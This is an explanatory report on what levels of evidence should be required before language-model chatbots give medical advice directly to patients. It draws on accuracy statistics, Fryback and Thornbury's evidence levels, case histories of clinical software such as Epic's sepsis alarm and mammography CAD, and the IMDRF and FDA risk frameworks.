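# What evidence to require before language models give medical advice to patients

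## Medical advice from language models and the levels of medical evidence

A language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to free-form questions. Some of these answers are medical advice, meaning they tell a particular person what may be wrong, how soon to seek care, or what treatment to take. The advice is patient-facing when it reaches the patient without a clinician checking it first. Medicine has established methods for testing whether a drug or diagnostic test benefits patients, but doctors, companies and regulators disagree about how much of this testing should apply to chatbots.

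Many people already ask language models about their health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported on 7 January that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at over 300 million by 23 July. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, reports that health care accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, that more than 40 million people worldwide send such messages every day, and that seven in ten of these conversations happen outside normal clinic hours.

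These are the company's own counts, and they include much besides advice (nearly 2 million messages a week concern health insurance). A June 2026 survey gives a better idea of what people want from the answers. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. About 20% use them to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That last use is triage, or judging how urgently a person needs care, and is where a wrong answer can do harm fastest.

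In 2026, several companies introduced products built around the habit. In January, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users and Anthropic unveiled Claude for Healthcare, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026). Amazon added an assistant called Health AI to the app of One Medical, its primary-care business, the same month, and began extending it to customers of its shopping site in March. Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health on 12 March and a preview for adult US subscribers in May. The company's consumer products receive over 50 million health questions a day, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health*. OpenAI began the general US release of ChatGPT Health in July, and Apple launched a health chatbot inside a research app on 15 November. Users can let these products draw on their own health data, such as medical records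 or fitness tracker readings.

### Information, advice and action

An explanation of what potassium does in the body is general information, which is the same for everyone and which readers can check against a textbook. Telling a user that their potassium is high enough that they need to go to a hospital tonight is advice. It can be wrong even when every general statement in it is right, because it depends on facts about the user that they may never have mentioned, such as kidney disease or a drug that raises potassium.

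Some systems also take actions, which makes a new kind of error possible. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Amazon's assistant can review lab results, connect members to clinicians and manage their medications. OpenAI warns users that a connected medication list may still include a drug the patient has stopped taking. The patient may notice the mistake if a chatbot only explains the list, but if it also sends a renewal request, someone else has to notice. Amazon's assistant sends the request to a One Medical clinician, so the action is not fully patient-facing in the sense above.

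The line between information and advice is less firm in use than in a product description. OpenAI stated in January that it did not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. In a report the same month, it described with apparent pride the case of a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. The daughter entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and read in the reply that they could signal a hypertensive crisis and possible stroke. The mother then measured her blood pressure and went to hospital. This is triage advice in any ordinary sense, and apparently good advice. A maker's statement of intended use matters a great deal in device law, but it does not determine what users do with the output. Connecting a patient's records blurs the line further, because an "explanation" of a lab result that draws on the patient's earlier results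 and current drugs is already specific to that patient.

The story is weak evidence. It has no comparator, which is the alternative we judge a system against, such as a web search, a call to a nurse, or nothing at all. Also, nobody collects the matching stories in which a reassuring reply kept someone at home.

### Measures of accuracy

The most common way to do better than stories is to give the model many cases with known answers and count its errors. Suppose the task is to spot emergencies. Four proportions describe the result:

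- Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the model flags as emergencies.
- Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have an emergency.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who really have none.

Under-triage means giving a case less urgent advice than it needs, and over-triage means giving it more urgent advice. Low sensitivity means that many emergencies are under-triaged, and low specificity means that many people with minor complaints get false alarms.

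Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, which the tester knows and the user does not. Predictive values start from the model's output, which is all the user has. The two are linked by how common emergencies are among the people asking (the prevalence):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

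A model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 70% if one user in five has an emergency, but below 2% if one in 500 does. A developer who tests the model on a set of cases with many emergencies and then releases it to people with mostly minor complaints, such as sore throats, should expect most of its alarms to be false.

Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, doesn't show how often the model misses a condition that is present. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a model that always answers "negative". If only 5% of medical notes document a condition, that model is 95% accurate but misses every case.

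Sensitivity also depends on which emergencies the testers choose. In a study published in February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), so its sensitivity was 48%. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction but failed on subtler ones such as diabetic ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure. A test made up only of strokes would have shown a much higher sensitivity. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and in June it published *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which reported gains in recognising urgent need. The model may well have improved, but the objection about typical use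 is harder to answer because it applies to good results as much as bad ones.

### Fryback and Thornbury's six levels

Radiology faced the same difficulty a generation earlier, when it was easy to mistake better pictures from better scanners for a benefit to patients. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury sorted the evidence on imaging tests into six levels. They wrote that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. The US hospital system Intermountain Healthcare still uses the scheme in its *Evidence Background*, where it notes that the decision to order a scan must also take possible harms into account.

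The scheme carries over to a chatbot, with some changes, because the reader of the result is now the patient.

| Level | For a scan | For a chatbot whose user is the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Are the images good enough to read? | Does the system give a complete, readable answer, and much the same answer when the user repeats or rewords the question? |
| 2. Accuracy | How sensitive and specific is the reading? | Is the advice right, given what a person without medical training actually types? |
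| 3. Effect on thinking | Does the referring doctor's diagnosis change? | Does the patient understand the answer and form a truer idea of what is wrong and how urgent it is? |
| 4. Effect on treatment | Does the plan for the patient change? | Does the patient act differently, and does any clinician they then see prescribe or test differently? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Is the patient healthier for it? | Is the patient healthier than with the comparator? |
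| 6. Value to society | Do the benefits justify the costs? | Do the benefits justify the costs, including those to people who never used the chatbot? |

Technical quality is a real hurdle for language models, even though they write fluent prose. McKinney and colleagues point out that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, and that the phrasing of a question can change its performance. A scanner that produced a different image on each pass would not advance to an accuracy study. Chatbot testers have to run each case several times and report how much the answers vary.

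A scan's accuracy depends mainly on the machine and the radiologist, but a chatbot relies on the patient to supply the evidence and guess which facts matter. Doctors who write test vignettes have usually made that selection for the model, including details such as a rash, a recent flight and a blood thinner, and leaving out irrelevant ones. A model's accuracy on these vignettes is therefore roughly an upper limit on its accuracy with a frightened patient describing their own symptoms.

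The larger change comes at the third level. Fryback and Thornbury had in mind a referring physician, who can disregard a strange report because it does not fit the patient in the room. A user without medical training has far less knowledge to check it against. McKinney and colleagues similarly argue that principles for evaluating tools in acute care transfer poorly to consumer wellness products, where no clinician is involved and the user makes the decision.

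Fryback and Thornbury's claim that the lower levels are necessary holds here only if "accuracy" means accuracy about the decision the patient will make. A chatbot can name the wrong disease and still triage correctly, sending the patient to the right place at the right time.

The six levels also differ from a ranking of study designs, though the two are easy to confuse. The levels classify studies by the question they address, while a ranking of designs shows how far their answers can be trusted. McKinney and colleagues describe one such ranking, which runs from tests on past data, through silent running on live cases, to randomised comparison with routine care. A well-run randomised trial that measures only whether patients felt better informed is strong evidence at level 3 but no evidence at level 5.

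### Why success at one level does not carry to the next

A patient outcome is what happens to the patient's health, such as recovery, complication, hospital admission, or death. A surrogate measure is what researchers measure instead, usually because it is quicker or cheaper. Diagnostic accuracy, user satisfaction, trust, and the number of tests a doctor orders are all surrogates. Using surrogates is legitimate, and McKinney and colleagues describe the trade-off: changes in measures close to the model are easier to attribute to it, while measures such as mortality are more meaningful but have many other causes. However, each step from a surrogate to a patient outcome also depends on something outside the model going right.

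A chatbot's accuracy leads to a patient's understanding only if the conversation between them works. In an Oxford trial summarised by ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), chatbots alone identified conditions in nearly 95% of cases, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time.

Patients who understand the advice must also be able to act on it. A Gallup study that PBS reported found that a small but significant share of respondents had turned to AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. Correct advice to see a doctor today helps them less than it helps someone with good insurance and a nearby clinic. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. The company presents that number as a sign of how useful ChatGPT is where care is scarce,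 and it may be one. But for people in these areas, "go to the emergency department" is also the hardest advice to follow, and a false alarm is most burdensome.

A large experiment in China tested whether a chatbot changed patients' treatment, but not whether it changed their health. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave or withheld access to the chatbot before more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital. Only 17% of the patients with access used it. Even so, among all patients with access, including those who didn't use it, the chance of leaving with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a base of 87%, and the chance of having a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. The chatbot's advice may explain these changes. In the conversation logs, it attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended tests without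 reservation 94.5% of the time.

Patients brought the advice to their consultations and it changed their care, mainly when their doctors described themselves as open to patients' input. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether this made anyone healthier. Some of the prescriptions that doctors didn't write were probably unnecessary, since antibiotics are known to be overused, but others may have been for drugs the patients needed. The extra tests may have found disease early or found nothing. Patients with access returned to the hospital within two weeks slightly less often (by 1.2 points, a marginal result), but the researchers warn that this may reflect care-seeking behaviour rather than better health. People stay away from a hospital when they recover and also when they are unhappy with it, and the patients with access reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow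 the doctor's advice.

A chatbot's value to society can also differ from its benefit to the patient. In the Chinese experiment, total spending did not change because savings on drugs roughly offset the extra spending on tests. A chatbot that sends many worried people to emergency departments may help a few of them but lengthen the wait for everyone else, including patients who have never used it.

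Most of the evidence that companies cite at launch ranks low on this scale. For its July release, OpenAI cited scoring guides that physicians wrote for realistic health scenarios, better scores on its benchmark HealthBench Professional (a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule), and extensive testing by physicians before release. This evidence concerns the quality and accuracy of answers. Apple's study app ranks a step higher because it looks at trust, understanding, helpfulness and how well the information helps patients deal with their doctors, though none of these is a patient outcome.

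### An invented example with 1,000 users

A hypothetical example shows how much benefit can be lost between the levels of evidence. Of 1,000 people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot, 20 have an emergency. The model has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would be respectable in a published test.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 882 | 883 |
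| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model catches 19 of the 20 emergencies. It also raises 98 false alarms, so the positive predictive value is 19 ÷ 117, or 16%: five out of six people who read that they need urgent care do not need it. (A program that told all 1,000 users to relax would be right 98% of the time, against 90.1% for this model.)

If 60% of the people flagged by the model act on the flag, 11.4 of the 19 true emergencies reach care on average. The benefit depends on how many people would have gone to hospital without the chatbot. If half of the 20 people with emergencies would have gone anyway, the gain is 1.4 emergencies per 1,000 users, which raises the share reaching care from 50% to 57%, even though the model finds 95% of emergencies. Meanwhile, 60% of the 98 people with false alarms, or roughly 59, go in needlessly. That is about 42 needless visits for each additional emergency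 that reaches care.

In this example, the patient's response limits the benefit most. Perfect sensitivity would raise the number of emergencies reaching care from 11.4 to 12, while increasing the share of people who act on a flag from 60% to 70% would raise it to 13.3. If that share fell below about 53%, fewer emergencies would reach care than with no chatbot, even if the model's accuracy did not change.

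The calculation rests on assumptions that an accuracy study cannot check. It assumes that the chatbot's advice replaces the user's own judgement, so someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital stays at home if the chatbot doesn't flag an emergency or the user doesn't follow the flag. If those 10 people go regardless, and the flag affects only the other 10, then 5.7 more emergencies reach care (10 × 0.95 × 0.6), about four times the original gain. The 59 needless visits are uncertain too, because some people without an emergency would have gone in without the chatbot. If one in ten of the 980 would have done so, a chatbot whose advice replaced their judgement would reduce needless visits by 39, from 98 to 59. The same model, with the same test score, could therefore modestly increase or reduce the load on emergency departments, depending on what people would have done without it and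 how they respond to its advice.

Even the better figures go no higher than level 4. Arriving at hospital helps a patient with a heart attack a great deal but helps less where an hour's delay makes no difference, so the chatbot must prevent fewer deaths or complications than the number of extra arrivals. To detect an effect of this size, a trial would need roughly 85,000 users in each group, which would give it an 80% chance of distinguishing 11.4 arrivals per 1,000 from 10 at the conventional 5% significance level.

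## Clinical software that tested well and failed in use

Some clinical software has lost much of its apparent benefit when used with patients. Mammography software, a hospital sepsis alarm, an eye-screening system, a cancer treatment adviser and several symptom checkers reached clinics or the public on evidence about their accuracy or their agreement with doctors. We remember these cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how often medical software fails, but they can help us work out which study would have caught the problem if done earlier.

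### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to follow up each mark. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising studies on test sets, which are collections of past mammograms from women whose cancer status is already known. In a later study of this type, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that an earlier screening had missed. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings instead of 17%. False alarms matter far more in ordinary US screening, where about 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, compared with about a quarter of the women in this test set.

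Payment did more than evidence to spread computer-aided detection (CAD) software. US radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

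In 2007, Joshua Fenton's team published a large study of everyday mammography practice at 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed (from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms). The National Cancer Institute estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. Fenton called it "unfortunate" that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

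Defenders of CAD reasonably replied that the mammograms dated from the technology's first years, when radiologists were still learning to use it, and that only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Sensitivity had risen from 80.4% to 84.0%, and the study may have been too small to confirm a real gain.

Lehman and colleagues dealt with most of this by analysing 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was practically identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was actually lower with it, though the researchers advise caution about this subgroup result. (Both studies were observational, so facilities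 or patients may have differed in ways that nobody measured.)

False marks help explain why computer-aided detection (CAD) software found cancers in tests but did not help radiologists find them. Lehman and colleagues point out that even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists also seem more likely to overlook a visible lesion when the software has not marked it. The early tests had measured accuracy on selected cases, but not radiologists' decisions in ordinary screening or what happened to the women as a result. By 2015 the United States was spending over $400 million a year on CAD.

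The measured benefit of CAD also depended on what it was compared with. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The single reader with CAD found almost the same share of cancers (87.2% against 87.7%) but recalled slightly more women. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, adding CAD had no measurable benefit. This kind of software may therefore be a fair substitute for a second radiologist even if it does little to help one who reads alone.

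### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

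Hospitals lacked external validation, which means testing a system on patients or places that played no part in building it, by people who did not build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported such a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33%. Most of the 843 patients it detected were already getting timely antibiotics, and only 183 were not.

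The gap between the two AUCs came largely from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Such a model learns to predict the sepsis that doctors have recognised, at the time they recognise it. When Singh's team removed the scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, the model lost much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition was not useful to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong under that definition. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

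Later tests of the Epic sepsis model also found poor performance. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

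False alarms also do harm that the AUC doesn't measure. Staff who receive too many start to ignore the true alerts too, which is known as alert fatigue. In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The same paper notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short-staffed.

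In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and could be tuned to each hospital's patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly what Epic had reported, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could get very different results. Even with the right threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

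The choice of what to count can also change how well the new version appears to perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied it in shadow deployment, where it scored live patients but its output was hidden from staff. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour. When they simulated the common practice of muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because early false alarms silenced later true ones. The study covered a single hospital network using the version without local tuning. The hourly figures depend on the time window, but they are closer to what a nurse on the ward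 would experience.

Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the alarm saves lives, and they call for research that does.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, who typically replies in one to two weeks. Google's system gave a result while the patient waited. In earlier tests, such systems had shown sensitivity and specificity above 90%.

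Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed a deep learning system in use and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system had been trained on high-quality scans and, as a precaution, rejected images below a certain quality. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with a rejected image then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in two hours.

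An accuracy figure for gradable images leaves out all these patients. Some of the missing evidence was at the lowest level, since nobody had established how often the system would produce a result under clinic conditions. Evidence about treatment was also missing, and a referral helps only a patient who can make the second trip. Google's researchers were looking for such problems before wide release and published what they found, but they did not measure whether any patient's sight suffered.

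The system's accuracy later held up in the field. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, it was 94.7% accurate at detecting vision-threatening disease. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. But the practical difficulties remained. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, listed slow internet, camera problems and the lack of shared electronic records, and said none yet had a validated solution.

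### IBM Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology took a cancer patient's details and ranked possible treatments for the oncologist. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. Much of the published evidence was about how often it agreed with doctors. In a 2018 study in *Annals of Oncology*, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's advice for 638 breast cancer patients at a Bengaluru hospital with the decisions of the hospital's specialist panel. They reported 93% agreement, counting a match whenever Watson had rated the panel's choice "recommended" or "for consideration".

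In July 2018, however, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from Watson. The developers had trained Watson on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records, and its recommendations reflected the preferences of a few specialists for each cancer. In one example, Watson suggested bevacizumab, which can cause severe bleeding, for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that this was a test case and not a real patient, so the documents are evidence of bad advice but not of harm to patients.

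Even a high rate of agreement with doctors is weak evidence that software helps patients. Software that agrees with the doctors does not change the patient's treatment, and the agreement rate does not show who is right when they disagree. To find out whether Watson helped, researchers would have needed to test whether oncologists changed their plans because of it and whether their patients then did better.

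### Symptom checkers and Babylon's exam score

Symptom checkers are the closest of these products to a patient-facing chatbot. They ask a lay user a series of questions, then list possible conditions or advise how soon to seek care. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Hannah Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and gave appropriate triage advice in 57%. Their triage advice was appropriate more often for emergencies (80%) than for cases suitable for self-care (33%), so they leaned towards over-triage. The checkers were already available to the public, but the study, like any vignette test, involved no real users.

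The British company Babylon Health made a much bolder claim in June 2018, when it announced at an event in London that its system had scored 81% on questions representative of the exam that qualifies British general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, objected that the questions came from revision materials and did not necessarily reflect the real test. Babylon also published a study using 100 vignettes, in which it rated its system's triage advice as safe 97% of the time, compared with 93% for a group of doctors.

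Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied in *The Lancet* that November. They pointed out that doctors, not lay users, had entered the symptoms. Babylon had used few cases and had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant, and one poorly performing doctor had pulled down the human average. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. They wanted testing in stages, first with vignettes, then with real users, and then in controlled trials.

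An exam score has further weaknesses as evidence for advice. Like a vignette, an exam question already supplies the relevant facts. The score also gives every question the same weight, so 81% could mean that the system gets obscure skin conditions wrong or that it misses heart attacks. And the pass mark was set for trainee doctors, for whom the exam is one of several requirements. Passing is meaningful for them because they also spend years treating patients under supervision.

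Babylon collapsed financially in 2023, but its exam claim had set a precedent, and developers of language models have since announced scores on medical licensing questions similarly.

### MASAI, a trial that measured missed cancers

Mammography also provides the best counter-example. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with an arrangement in which software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of the two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

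The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This is a much better measure than the number of cancers detected, because software that only picked up more harmless growths would raise that number without reducing the number missed. CAD in the United States had shown something like this pattern, with more early, non-invasive lesions found but no more invasive cancers.

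MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with the software was not worse than screening without it by more than 20%, a margin fixed in advance. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so the software met the criterion for non-inferiority.

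ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further, describing a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also includes no difference and a modest increase. The evidence is stronger that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses had found a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected.

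The researchers tested the software within a complete screening workflow, compared it with the care women would otherwise have received, and followed the women long enough to count the cancers each approach missed. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, and other countries have different readers and screening schedules. But a health service deciding whether to adopt the software has a direct answer to its main worry, that fewer human readings would mean more missed cancers.

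It is also a reason not to conclude too much from the failures. Earlier software had failed at broadly the same task in US practice, but that did not mean computers could not help with mammograms.

### Which lessons transfer to language models

The lesson about external validation applies most directly to chatbots. Epic's own figures were not fraudulent, but they gave hospitals a poor idea of how the sepsis alarm would perform. A company that writes the cases, picks the scoring rule and runs the test for its own chatbot is making similar choices, and outsiders need to be able to make different ones. Results should also be tied to the version tested. The first sepsis model's failure was no reason to reject the second, which scored better, but hospitals still running the first did not benefit from the improvement.

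Evaluations of chatbots also have the problem of treating doctors' behaviour as the right answer. Epic's model learned when doctors suspected sepsis, and Watson learned what a few specialists preferred. Physicians write the scoring guides that developers use for chatbots, so a high score shows that those physicians would approve of the answer. This is useful, particularly for identifying plainly dangerous advice, but their approval is still a surrogate measure of patient outcomes.

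Alert fatigue applies less directly to chatbots. A sepsis alarm can interrupt a nurse dozens of times without being asked, while a chatbot mostly answers people who chose to ask. If a chatbot ends every reply by recommending a doctor, users might learn to skip that line, even when they need a doctor. This seems plausible, but the hospital studies do not show it.

Chatbots may have a different problem from the one seen in the Thai clinics. Google's system rejected bad photographs, which inconvenienced patients. When a patient describes symptoms vaguely or incompletely, a language model can give a fluent answer with no sign that it lacks the facts. Tests therefore have to include poor descriptions, and count both how often the model failed to ask for information it needed and how often its caution sent someone on a needless trip.

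The biggest difference between these tools and a chatbot for patients is who uses the output. Radiologists, nurses and oncologists reviewed the output of most of these tools and could reject a bad recommendation, as they did with nearly all of CAD's marks. Lay users are much less able to do this, so an error rate that is tolerable in a clinician's tool may be dangerous in a patient's. (A trial in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians, is a closer parallel to the older tools.) On the other hand, CAD had to improve on a trained radiologist already reading the image, while someone asking a chatbot at night may otherwise have only a search engine. Advice that would add nothing to a doctor's judgement could still be better than that.

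Most of these tools also had a narrow job, which made them far easier to test. The MASAI trial needed nearly 106,000 women to test one use of AI in reading mammograms. A chatbot may handle chest pain, a child's fever and a change of blood-pressure drug. The error rate and the harm from a mistake differ for each, so a good trial result for one would be weak evidence about the others.

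## Stating the claim, the comparison and the risk

The claim that a chatbot "helps with your health" is too vague to test, because no result would show it to be false. The developer first has to replace it with a claim that specifies who will use the chatbot, for what decision, in what setting, with what supervision, and compared with what. Each of these details changes what evidence the claim needs.

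If nurses on a telephone line type in the symptoms, researchers can run the test with nurses. But nurses know which facts matter, so if patients type in the symptoms, researchers have to run the test with patients. A claim that covers "anyone" also covers newborn babies, in whom a fever alone can be an emergency, so the developer has to test that group separately or exclude it from the claim.

The decision a chatbot supports determines which errors to count. A developer who claims that a chatbot explains lab results has to show that patients understand them afterwards. If the chatbot also tells patients whether to act on the results, the main error to look for is under-triage, which means understating how urgently a patient needs care.

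The setting affects how common emergencies are, which in turn affects how many alarms are false. It also affects what happens after a mistake. A patient in a waiting room who gets a falsely reassuring answer will still see a doctor within the hour, but the same patient at home at midnight may go to bed instead of seeking care.

"Supervised by doctors" can mean that a doctor approves each answer before the patient sees it, or that a doctor reviews a sample of conversations the next day. In the first case, researchers have to test the doctor and the model together, including how often the doctor lets a bad answer through. In the second, the model is still advising patients directly, and the review comes too late for someone who had a heart attack overnight.

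### The IMDRF grid

Regulators already ask for part of this. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published *Software as a Medical Device* in 2014. It sets out a "definition statement" in which the developer describes how much the software's output matters to the decision, how serious the patient's condition is, and which functions are essential. The statement doesn't include a comparator, so the developer has to add one.

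The first two parts of the statement place the software in one of four categories, with IV having the greatest potential impact on patients:

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output that "informs" care triggers no immediate or near-term action. Output that "drives" care guides the next test or treatment, and this category includes triage. Output in the "treat or diagnose" category leads directly to treatment or supplies the diagnosis itself. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious condition usually leaves the user more time to notice a mistake.

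The forum treats software for lay users with a serious condition and no professional support as software for a critical condition, which raises it by one category. Software that its maker offers for several conditions takes the highest category among them. A chatbot for "any symptom" therefore belongs in the critical row, even if most of its users have colds.

The grid fits some patient-facing advice awkwardly. IMDRF puts a calculator that helps diabetic patients choose a mealtime insulin dose in Category II, but if those patients use it without professional support, the lay-user rule seems to move it to Category III. The grid also puts a chatbot that diagnoses a heart attack in Category IV and a triage chatbot that only tells the user whether to go to hospital in Category III. For a person at home with chest pain, a mistake by either could have the same result.

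### The FDA's two axes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a newer grid in August 2026. It appears in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comment and sets no policy. One axis is the severity of harm if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

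- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- Information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the device consultancy Innolitics, describes several of the FDA's examples, which show how the axes work together.

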